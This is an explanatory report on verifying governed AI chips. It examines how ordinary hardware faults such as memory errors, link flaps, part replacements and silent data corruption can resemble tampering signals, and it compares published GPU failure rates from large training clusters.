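# Hardware failures and silent data corruption as background noise in detecting tampering with AI chips

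## AI chips built to be checked, and why ordinary faults matter

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large amounts of matrix arithmetic used in training and running AI models. Most accelerators in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of those. A governed AI chip is an accelerator with built-in or external mechanisms that let an outside party, the verifier, check how and where people use it. The verifier could be a regulator, a treaty body or another state.

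A verifier looks for signs that someone has tampered with a chip, but chips in large data centers also misbehave for ordinary reasons. Memory cells fail, servers crash, technicians swap out parts, and occasionally a processor returns a wrong number without warning. Some of these events look like tampering. A signal that could indicate tampering but has an ordinary cause is called a benign anomaly. A verifier who cannot recognize benign anomalies will either accuse honest operators or ignore alarms.

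Policy writers often focus on chips because chips are easier to track than the other inputs to AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and a count of arithmetic operations roughly indicates a model's likely capability. Training a leading model also takes a very large number of accelerators, which few companies can make.

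### What a verifier wants to know

Governments first want to know where a chip is. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but some get there anyway. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

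A chip's location does not establish who holds it or who is using it. The owner of a GPU in a permitted building can rent it over the internet to a customer in another country.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train, but regulators depend on the developers' own figures for how much computation they used. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

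Finally, a verifier wants to know whether anyone has altered the chip, and the answers to its other questions depend on this one. Many proposals rely on attestation, in which a chip cryptographically signs a statement about its identity and the firmware (low-level control code) it runs. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracts that key can make a smuggled chip pass for one that never left its approved data center.

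### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

A tamper-proof chip would withstand every attempt to change it, while a determined attacker may be able to alter a tamper-evident chip but would leave a trace that an inspector can find afterwards, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle.

Ansari argues for relying on tamper evidence against states, and the record of secure hardware supports this. Intel built protected areas called SGX enclaves into its processors, and researchers repeatedly broke into them with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. A state that owns the chips has an advantage over those researchers because it can keep the hardware in its own laboratories for years. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot make diversion impossible, but it combines accounting, inspections and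 remote surveillance so that a country that diverts material has to expect discovery.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar position except on promises about the future. For checking what a developer has already done, they consider it enough that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed, since a few altered chips cannot train a leading model. Promises about the future need stronger protection, because a government that no longer cares about getting caught could break the seals and carry on. For that case, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone forces it open.

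A false alarm from a tamper-evident enclosure leads to an unnecessary inspection, while one from an enclosure that disables the chip takes a working accelerator out of service. With either design, a trace is useful to an inspector only if chips that have not been tampered with rarely produce the same one.

### The flexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne's report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, contains one of the most developed designs, called flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. It has two main parts. The guarantee processor, a small processor with an open design that anyone can audit, monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against agreed rules, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run. The secure enclosure surrounds the hardware and protects it against physical tampering. In the strongest version, called an interlock, the guarantee processor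 sits directly on the accelerator's data path, so the verifier does not have to trust the accelerator's own records of its activity. One way to build this is to modify the network card, which already carries data to other machines. Developers could show that they had kept to the rules without handing over their models, and the rules could change only if enough of the parties named in advance approved. The 25 design goals include keeping false positives in tamper detection rare and not making accelerators much less reliable.

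### What exists at the end of 2026

FlexHEG remains a proposal. Petrie and Aarne wanted it in data centers by 2027, but they estimated that a version built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips, counting from the day a manufacturer started work. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they published, that would have meant the end of 2028 at the earliest. They therefore give a good deal of attention to parts that technicians could add to existing servers.

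Ansari rated the readiness of 20 governance mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table combines those ratings with what Nvidia now offers.

| What the verifier wants to know | Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | Location estimate from reply times | In limited use; weak against a capable adversary |
| Who holds it | On-site inspection | Available now, but labor-intensive |
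| Who holds it | Registry of individual chips | Near-term, according to Ansari |
| What it computes | Power and workload monitoring | Available now where operators cooperate |
| What it computes | Operation counters secure enough for governance; proof of training | Needs research and development |
| Whether anyone altered it | Signed firmware check | In daily use on newer Nvidia chips |
| Whether anyone altered it | Guarantee processor in a secure enclosure | Needs research and development |

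Nvidia's customers run the closest thing to a governed fleet. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. The tool began as an optional service, and Nvidia has not said when the new requirement takes effect.

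According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence runs a small program on each server that streams health data to a cloud service. Every day, or on demand, the program also collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with its own key. An Nvidia server compares these measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The same program reports memory errors, link faults and overheating, so a verifier would receive evidence of tampering and evidence of wear through the same channel.

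The service has clear limits as a governance tool. Its signed check works on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it offers only monitoring for the older Hopper chips. The program also runs on a server that the operator controls. Nvidia insists that the GPUs themselves contain no tracking hardware or kill switches (quoted in PC Guide, *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*).

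To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives one millisecond after the challenge was sent must be within about 100 kilometers. Several servers in different places narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than a million dollars over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that puts the precision at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify the country in most cases but not to distinguish between two neighboring data centers.

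No US law yet requires any of this. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The term is broad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any one option, such as location pings or on-site audits, would be enough, and that "periodic" audits would leave an operator time to move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about timing is sound. It matters especially for tamper evidence, because a broken seal can't reveal tampering if the inspector never sees the chip.

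Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether location tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip. Both sides may be right, because a prototype on a few chips provides little evidence of how many false alarms would occur across a hundred thousand.

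By December 3, 2026, the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the Senate Banking Committee's chair now supported a group of chip bills. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), one advocate gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

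### The parts that fail

The term "AI chip" is used loosely for an assembly of parts, each of which can fail in its own way. The processor does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package hold the model and the data in use. NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, and it is much faster than an ordinary network. The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a small control processor on the GPU that handles startup and management. If it hangs, the GPU may be unusable even if all its other parts work.

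The GPU sits in a host server with its own processors, memory, power supplies and operating system. The server also runs Nvidia's driver, which controls the GPU and writes a numbered fault report, called an XID code, when something goes wrong. A network card links the server to the rest of the cluster. In some flexHEG variants, the network card would also serve as the guarantee processor, so the checking would depend on a part that already fails for ordinary reasons.

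Whatever the part, a fault has one of three outcomes for the work in progress.

- **A crash.** The GPU or its server stops, and a training job that spans thousands of GPUs usually stops with it.
- **A detected error.** Checking circuits catch the fault and the driver records it. HBM, for example, stores extra bits under an error-correcting code (ECC), which can repair small errors and flag many larger ones that it cannot repair. The job may continue, or the operator may have to restart it.
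- **A silent wrong answer.** The hardware produces an incorrect result and nothing reports a problem. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC). Arithmetic circuits generally lack the thorough checking that memory has, which is one reason it happens.

A detected error can turn into a crash a moment later, so the same fault can appear twice in an operator's logs. To a remote verifier, a crash might look like a chip that has vanished, a detected error like a chip with odd logs, and silent data corruption like a chip whose results do not match the declared work.

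### Events per million GPU-hours

Operators publish failure figures in forms that resist comparison, such as interruptions per training run, hours between errors on one server, or the share of GPUs that fail in a year. A common unit fixes this. One GPU-hour is one GPU in service for one hour, and the rate is

events per million GPU-hours = events ÷ (number of GPUs × hours) × 1,000,000.

Suppose a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 GPUs logs 18 faults in 30 days (720 hours). It has accumulated 720,000 GPU-hours, so its fault rate is 18 ÷ 720,000 × 1,000,000 = 25 events per million GPU-hours. Inverting the rate gives the mean time between errors (MTBE), which is 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years, for a single GPU. One GPU would therefore seem very dependable, but the cluster's operators would see a fault every 40 hours on average.

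The average doesn't show whether eighteen faults came from eighteen GPUs or from a single bad one, and an inspector would treat those cases very differently.

A fleet of 100,000 chips, about the number that Fleet Intelligence covers, accumulates 876 million GPU-hours in a year, so even a fault that happens once per million GPU-hours would occur 876 times.

Nobody has published a false-alarm record for a fleet of governed chips. Ansari notes that even for power monitoring, one of the mechanisms available today, no study has measured how often it mistakes other computing for AI training. Nvidia probably holds the nearest equivalent to such a record in the daily pass-or-fail results from its newer GPUs, but it has not released them. Operators have published a good deal about how often ordinary hardware breaks, and any estimate of how many alarms an honest operator would generate has to start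 from those figures.

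## How hardware faults turn into signs of possible tampering

Counting benign anomalies requires knowing which faults a verifier would notice. Proposals for checking AI chips rely on six warning signs: a chip stops answering, its serial number is missing or has changed, its attestation fails, its usage record or power draw does not fit the declared work, its results do not match a recomputation, or the pattern of its traffic with other chips changes. Ordinary faults can cause any of these. Operators have described the faults in some detail, but the link between a fault and a verifier's alarm is mostly inferred.

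### A memory error that took 19 hours to repair

Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, has 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, a mix of A100s and newer H100s. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 2.5 years of its logs and traced one fault from start to finish.

Two bits flipped in the same piece of data in an H100's memory. The error-correcting code can repair one flipped bit but can only detect two, so the driver logged XID 48 and the job on that GPU failed. The GPU can replace a faulty row of memory cells with a spare, which engineers call row remapping, but the replacement takes effect only when the GPU resets. The scheduler first had to drain the server, which meant sending it no new jobs for 19 hours. Delta's H100 servers hold four GPUs each, so one bad row of memory made up to 76 GPU-hours unavailable for new work.

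The reset itself can be quick. After another H100 memory error on Delta, a reboot restored the server in two minutes. But when the GSP, the small control processor, failed on an A100, its server was down for about 23 hours. Much of a long recovery is probably spent waiting for other users' jobs on the same server to finish or for staff to get to it.

A verifier watching during those 19 hours would have seen the job stop partway in the usage record and power draw drop on the failed GPU while its neighbors kept running. The GPU would have missed any location check during the reset and sent a fresh attestation afterwards. An operator who wanted to open the server and alter a chip would leave much the same evidence by stopping the job, draining the server, taking it offline for most of a day, and bringing it back. The main difference is that the memory error produces an XID 48 entry, but that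 entry is in a log the operator controls.

### A chip that does not answer

A chip stops responding when a smuggler unplugs it to ship it abroad, or when someone takes it to a laboratory to extract its key. Remote location checks should detect both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes these checks among the ways to track chips under an international agreement.

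Faulty GPUs can stop responding too. Nvidia's driver reports XID 79 when a GPU has "fallen off the bus", meaning the server can no longer reach it over the internal connection between them. Cui and colleagues say the usual causes are a loose fit between GPU and motherboard, or contacts that fail after repeated heating and cooling. A GPU also stops responding to the driver when its GPU System Processor hangs. Both faults need a reset or a visit from staff. If staff reboot the whole server, its healthy GPUs stop responding as well.

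A slow reply is less of a problem than a missing one. If congestion stretches the round trip from one millisecond to ten, the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers instead of 100. The check becomes less precise, but it never places an untampered chip in the wrong country.

### Link flapping

A healthy chip can also look absent when the network between it and the verifier briefly fails. A link flaps when it drops and comes back, sometimes several times in a row. The usual cause is an optical transceiver, the plug-in part that converts electrical signals to light and back. Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, reproduces an industry projection in which transceivers flap about 33 times as often as they fail outright. Borrill is promoting a rival network design and did not check the projection independently, but it is not controversial that flaps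 far outnumber outright failures.

The flap may last milliseconds, but the server can appear to be missing for longer because software at the other end cannot directly detect that a machine is dead. Instead, it treats a machine as dead if no reply arrives in time. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running work across many servers, waits 40 seconds before it declares a server unreachable and by default another 300 seconds before it evicts the server's work. For up to five minutes, the server can be running its jobs normally while the control software counts it as gone. Some network equipment prolongs this apparent absence by design. One common protocol for detecting dead links checks less often after three flaps in 15 seconds, so it takes longer to detect that the link has recovered.

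Repair makes the absence longer. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft run the networks of their largest training clusters. Under the older practice, staff took a flapping link out of service until it had been repaired and tested, so a fault of a few seconds could remove a link for far longer. Technicians also disturb neighboring cables while they work, which makes those links flap too. The newer network leaves links in service during repairs and routes traffic around them while they are down. But if the port that connects a server to the network fails and stays down, OpenAI still bans the whole server and reports it for repair.

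Even two genuine records of the same flap can disagree. In one training job on 50,000 GPUs, a transceiver glitched and flapped all four of its links, which connected to four different servers. The network cards and the switch recorded slightly different times for the outage. A verifier who cross-checked the two logs for forgery would have found a discrepancy even though nobody had tampered with them.

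These observations come from the network that carries training traffic, but a location check would probably use the data center's ordinary network. The two networks use similar parts, so flaps should also affect location checks, though the rate on the ordinary network is unknown. A verifier can handle most flaps by repeating the check a few minutes later, but it would have had to keep retrying for at least a day to cover the two long recoveries on Delta.

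### A serial number out of place

Inspectors can also check chips in person. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors record each chip's unique identifier and compare the list with the declared inventory. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. A missing identifier could mean someone has diverted the chip, and a different identifier in a chip's slot could mean someone has swapped it.

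Technicians routinely replace faulty chips. Delta's staff replaced four A100s that would not boot and two H100s with memory errors that row remapping could not fix. Each replacement put a new serial number in an old slot. On Delta's H100 servers, the GPU shares a module with the host processor, so a swap probably changed the processor's identifier too. The old part then goes on a shelf or back to its maker, possibly in another country, and a repaired unit may return weeks later to a different server. An inspector who arrives in the meantime finds an expected chip missing from the racks and an unfamiliar one in its slot.

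Some protections against tampering would make these cases harder to sort out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could respond to intrusion by deleting the key it needs to boot. A technician would then see a GPU that does not boot, the same symptom that led to the four A100 replacements, and would send it away with the evidence inside. The paper also discusses component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and stop working if someone has recombined them. This hinders an attacker who takes a system apart and reassembles it, but it would also prevent a technician from finding a faulty part by moving a working GPU to another server.

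Software can cause the same confusion without anyone touching a machine. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a monitoring system that can automatically reboot, delete and create servers in IBM's cloud when something fails. If a replacement server moves the job to different chips, the operator's records will show the change only if someone logged it.

### Unexpected firmware

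Attestation is supposed to reveal altered firmware, including an old version that an attacker has reinstalled because it has a known weakness. Baker and colleagues build on attestation by having chips sign certificates that describe the work the chips have done.

A broken GPU usually fails to send an attestation, so it counts among the silent chips. Reports with wrong values are more likely to come from maintenance. During a firmware update, some machines run the new version while their neighbors still run the old one, and Borrill lists version mismatches between GPUs among the causes of NVLink trouble. A spare GPU stored for months may have firmware several versions behind the rest of the cluster.

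Fixing a fault can change what a chip reports. Delta's staff saw GSP and NVLink errors become less common after driver upgrades, so installing new software is a normal way to fix faulty hardware. Cui and colleagues also note that Amazon's cloud division recommends disabling the GSP because it values stability over the speed the GSP adds. Turning off a control processor might look very suspicious to a verifier. Whether the change would fail an attestation depends on which settings the reference values cover.

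None of the published failure records includes an attestation result, so all of these matches between hardware faults and signs of tampering are inferred. False alarms caused by updates should be the easiest to clear up, since an operator can announce an update in advance and a verifier can accept both the old and new versions for a week.

### Gaps in the record and odd power readings

Some proposals ask operators to account for every hour of chip time. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that keeps a registry of what its chips did and then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues would check such claims with outside sensors, such as power meters. One of their methods comes down to a simple formula:

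chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The verifier assumes a high value so that an operator cannot hide extra work by claiming to be inefficient. As a result, an honest operator whose chips fall short of that value because of faults can appear to be hiding work. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips running for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 50% utilization and faults hold the real figure to 47.5%, the declared work accounts for only 95% of that time. The missing 360,000 chip-hours equal the output of 500 chips running secretly for the whole month.

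Faults lower utilization in several ways. When a GPU fails, the job usually restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in training, and repeats the work done since then. The chips draw full power during the repeat but produce nothing new to declare. Drained servers sit idle, leaving a gap in the record. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* reports that finding a faulty network card can require communication tests across the cluster. The operator may not have declared those tests.

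A fault can also slow a chip without any error message. Borrill describes connections between a GPU and its server that drop from 32 to 2.5 billion transfers per second, about 13 times slower, with no error reported. Baker and colleagues list declared work that runs unnecessarily slowly among the signs of hidden computing. A degraded connection would produce that sign even if the operator were hiding nothing, and the operator might not know why the work was slow.

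### Results that do not match

A verifier could repeat part of a declared computation on trusted hardware. If the results differ, the operator may have declared the wrong model, data or code, or may have altered the chip. Baker et al. and Scher and Thiergart both include this check.

A GPU with silent data corruption would also fail a check in which a verifier recomputes its work. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* reports occasional sudden spikes in the training loss, the measure of a model's error, and traces them to one faulty GPU. No verifier was recomputing that work, but the corrupted steps should not have matched a clean run. Operators usually remove such a GPU and send it back. If they do so before the verifier raises a question, the one piece of hardware that could reproduce the wrong answer is no longer available to test.

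### Traffic in the wrong pattern

Chips in a training run exchange data in a regular rhythm. Baker and colleagues propose installing network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the traffic, and checking whether the sample fits the declared job. Scher and Thiergart focus more on capping the traffic. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data freely within the group but would have only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text, which is far too little to join a larger training run. A cheater would have to bypass the tap, run an undeclared job or connect the group to others.

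Flapping links also change the rhythm of traffic. In the 50,000-GPU job, throughput fell by about a quarter during the minute of flaps and then recovered. In another job on 75,000 GPUs, a switch stayed powered up but stopped forwarding packets, and about a quarter of the connections lost data. The job survived because the network spreads each transfer over many paths and stops using a path when packets go missing. A tap on one affected cable would have recorded its traffic stopping as the network moved it to other paths. On older networks, such faults often crashed the job. As networks get better at tolerating faults, verifiers should expect fewer crashed jobs and more unusual traffic.

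One slow link can affect a whole cluster, since the GPUs wait for each other. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulated a cluster of 256,000 nodes in which one link to a node failed and its traffic was lost until the network adapted. The slowest exchanges between GPUs took 53% longer if adapting took 100 milliseconds, and 260% longer if it took 300 milliseconds. Nvidia ran these simulations and sells the network product the paper describes, but the results suggest that a tap far from the fault could detect it.

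Repairs and monitoring also add traffic. When a GPU in a capped group of 128 fails, its replacement has to come from outside the group, so a legitimate repair would look like a change of membership. OpenAI's monitoring software probes every link every millisecond, even when no job is running, so a verifier would see traffic on an idle cluster. The probes could also help the verifier, because they record which links were down and when, but the operator produces that record and the verifier would want some way to check it.

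### The matches in one table

"Documented" means an operator or researcher has recorded the fault causing the effect in a real cluster. "Inferred" means the fault should cause the effect, given how the fault and the check work, but nobody has reported seeing it.

| What the verifier sees | Possible tampering | Ordinary cause | What repair adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stops answering | Chip removed or shipped away | GPU falls off the bus; GSP hangs | Reboot silences the whole server | Documented |
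| Healthy chip misses a location check | Same | Link flap | Link or server stays out until tested | Inferred; flaps documented on training networks |
| Serial number missing or new | Diversion or swap | GPU will not boot; memory beyond repair | Spare installed; old part sent away | Replacements documented; failed counts inferred |
| Attestation fails | Altered or outdated firmware | Half-finished update; old spare | Driver upgrade; GSP turned off | Inferred |
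| Gap in usage record | Hidden work | Crash followed by draining | Idle hours; undeclared tests | Documented |
| Power or speed does not fit | Hidden work | Repeated work after a restart; slow connection | Tests draw power | Inferred |
| Recomputed result differs | False declaration; altered chip | GPU corrupts data silently | Faulty GPU leaves the site | Corruption documented; mismatch inferred |
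| Traffic changes pattern | Bypassed tap; undeclared job | Link flap; failed switch | Spare joins from outside the group | Documented, except the spare |

Heat, vibration or a power failure might also set off alarms from sensors in a secure enclosure. The table leaves out these alarms because the clusters with published failure records do not have such enclosures.

### False alarms in the verification literature

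The governance papers describe false alarms as a problem but give few numbers. Ansari found none for power monitoring. The closest figure in that review is 95% accuracy, for software that recognizes AI training from power, network and chip-activity data in cooperative cloud environments. At that accuracy, the software would mislabel 50 of every 1,000 workloads, but the figure doesn't show how many of those 50 would be honest customers flagged as secret trainers.

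Petrie and Aarne suggest rough limits for flexHEG's added cost but give no figure for how rare false positives should be. To keep the system reliable, they would either allow regular maintenance or have the system tolerate partial failures. Regular maintenance requires opening the equipment, which is the event a tamper-evident enclosure is meant to record. Tolerating failures avoids that, but the operator then keeps paying for broken chips inside sealed boxes.

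Wasil and colleagues give a historical precedent and a way to evade detection for each of their ten methods, but they do not do the same for innocent causes of suspicious results. This is typical of the field, where researchers have thought much more about cheating than about hardware faults such as loose connectors.

Baker and colleagues go furthest, suggesting that the verifier assume a utilization that operators can reach in practice, and even help them reach it, to avoid false alarms in chip-hour accounting. They call hardware errors in recomputation "very rare", citing rates of up to one or thirty memory errors per billion device-hours, and recommend redoing any computation that shows a large discrepancy.

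This is too optimistic for two reasons. First, those rates describe random memory errors and leave out GPUs with a lasting fault in their arithmetic circuits, which can make errors repeatedly. Second, redoing the computation helps only if the error happened during the verifier's own rerun. If the operator's chip made the error, the declared result stays wrong, and every error-free rerun will show the same mismatch.

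Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to evidence that stays ambiguous. The verifier could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand more intrusive access, and in extreme cases have clusters switched off while it investigates. Clarification would suit most of the faults described here, provided the operator has kept good repair records. The most troubling option for an honest operator is a partial or probabilistic penalty, which is meant to stop cheaters from spreading a violation over many ambiguous incidents. Hardware faults also produce many ambiguous incidents, so the largest honest operators would be penalized most unless the verifier first subtracts the number expected for a fleet's size.

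## How often hardware interrupts large training runs

Any of the faults described so far can raise a false alarm, so a verifier needs to know how often they happen. The best public evidence comes from companies that train large language models. They count interruptions because one broken GPU can halt a whole training job, and each halt is expensive.

An interruption is an unplanned stop of a training job for any reason. Interruption counts are only a rough guide to hardware faults, because software bugs cause some interruptions and some hardware faults never stop a job.

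### Llama 3

The best-known figures date from 2024, when Meta published its record of 54 days of training for its largest Llama 3 model. The job ran on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected. The conversion goes like this:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours = 21.2 million GPU-hours

419 interruptions ÷ 21.2 million GPU-hours = 19.7 per million GPU-hours

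On average, the job stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. The GPU count is a maximum, so the true rate may be slightly higher.

Meta also listed the cause of each interruption, but the list contains an error. Faulty GPUs account for 148 of the 419 interruptions, which is 35.3%, but the printed figure is 30.1%. The count is probably right, because the counts add up to exactly 419 while the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. The error carried over into Meta's summary, which attributes 58.7% of interruptions to all GPU problems together, while the counts give 268 of 419, or 64%. Borrill repeats the 30.1%.

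*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly states that Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. Dividing 54 days by 2.78 hours gives 466, the total number of interruptions, which includes planned stops and software bugs. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, or about one every four hours and 15 per million GPU-hours.

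### Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs

Meta has since published a second record. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Servers of this kind usually hold eight GPUs, so:

1,000 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 192,000 GPU-hours

2.3 interruptions ÷ 0.192 million GPU-hours = 12.0 per million GPU-hours

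The job had 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues do not give its length, but if both figures cover the same period, it ran for about ten weeks and used about 57 million GPU-hours. With these estimates, its interruptions can be compared with Llama 3's by cause.

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3: count | Per million GPU-hours | Later job: count | Per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
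| Faulty GPU (later "faulty GPU compute") | 148 | 7.0 | 50 | 0.9 |
| HBM | 72 | 3.4 | 155 | 2.7 |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | not listed | – | 122 | 2.2 |
| Software bug | 54 | 2.5 | 48 | 0.8 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 1.6 | 36 | 0.6 |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 1.5 | 42 | 0.7 |
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.1 |
| GPU System Processor | 17 | 0.8 | not listed | – |
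| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 0.3 | 61 | 1.1 |
| Silent data corruption or numerical error | 6 | 0.3 | 37 | 0.7 |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Kernel fault or system reboot | not listed | – | 77 | 1.4 |
| Everything else | 26 | 1.2 | 12 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **419** | **19.7** | **678** | **12.0** |

HBM is now the top cause, with 23% of interruptions, up from 17% for Llama 3. This is because interruptions from faulty GPUs, previously the top cause, fell much faster than those from HBM, which fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 2.7 per million GPU-hours. Part of the drop in faulty GPUs may come from relabeling, since the new PCIe category includes GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors. But even if every PCIe interruption were counted as a faulty GPU, the combined rate would be 3.0 per million GPU-hours, less than half the earlier rate for faulty GPUs.

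Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement to fixes for specific faults and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a bad GPU keeps it from stopping the job, but someone still takes it out of service, and a verifier who tracks individual chips would notice the removal. The fall from 20 to 12 therefore probably overstates the drop in hardware failures that such a verifier would see.

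### Smaller clusters and the problem of counting

Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, analyzed one that trained a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025. The cluster had 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in 63 servers, three of them spares. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failure events in 55 days:

504 GPUs × 55 days × 24 hours = 665,280 GPU-hours

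17 events ÷ 0.665 million GPU-hours = 25.6 per million GPU-hours

Over the same 55 days, the cluster went down 14 times, and Lablup also counts 21 failures of individual servers, since several sometimes failed during one downtime. The failure rate is 21, 26 or 32 per million GPU-hours, depending on whether the count used is 14, 17 or 21. Seventeen events is also a small sample. If the failures were independent, the record would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 41 per million GPU-hours, so the cluster's failure rate may be no worse than Llama 3's.

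Counting restarts would have given a much larger number. Over a slightly longer period, Lablup's software automatically retried failed jobs in 12 chains of repeated attempts. The chains contained 73 attempts, and only four ended with training running again. A verifier who counted each attempt as a new event would record about six times as many events as an operator who counted each chain once.

An older and smaller cluster had a higher rate. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, a 2017 model, that served language models to users for a year. They had 58 incidents in 1.12 million GPU-hours, or 52 per million. These incidents disrupted a service instead of a training job, and 50 of them needed only a software restart or a reboot.

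### The ByteRobust figures

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, manages its training jobs with a system called ByteRobust. Wan and colleagues report that in three months it identified 38,236 explicit failures, which come with a clear error message, and 5,948 implicit ones, in which a job hangs or slows down without explanation. They also describe a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Borrill puts these facts together and assigns all of the failures to that one job. If that were correct, the rate would be:

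9,600 GPUs × 90 days × 24 hours = 20.7 million GPU-hours

44,184 failures ÷ 20.7 million GPU-hours = about 2,100 per million GPU-hours

That rate is more than a hundred times Llama 3's, and it cannot be right. It would mean a failure every three minutes, but restarting a job of this size often took more than ten minutes, and the job still spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

The failures come from all 778,135 training jobs that ran on ByteDance's platform in those three months. Wan and colleagues do not say how many GPU-hours those jobs used, so the total gives a rate of about six failures per 100 jobs but not a rate per GPU-hour.

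The number of implicit failures is either 5,948 or 6,096, depending on whether it includes 148 cases in which training produced NaN ("not a number") values, which ByteDance's table classes as implicit. The smaller figure is the sum of 5,506 hangs and 442 slowdowns. The table's rows for explicit failures add up to 39,687, which is 1,451 more than the figure in the text, and Wan and colleagues do not explain the difference. The table also lists 9,582 manual restarts, in which engineers stopped a job to change its code or data.

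Much of the table would not interest a verifier, including the 6,095 entries for overloaded host processors, 5,567 for hosts running out of memory and 2,755 for full disks. The largest category, with 19,968 entries, is errors in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. These errors can come from a broken chip or a programming mistake.

A smaller, more useful table shows how engineers or software resolved each incident in two jobs, each on 9,600 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation. In the three-month job, the system removed at least one server and restarted on others in 143 incidents, or 6.9 per million GPU-hours. The one-month job had 80 such incidents in 6.9 million GPU-hours, or 11.6 per million. These rates leave out failures that a simple restart fixed. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, such restarts resolved 22.7% of failures.

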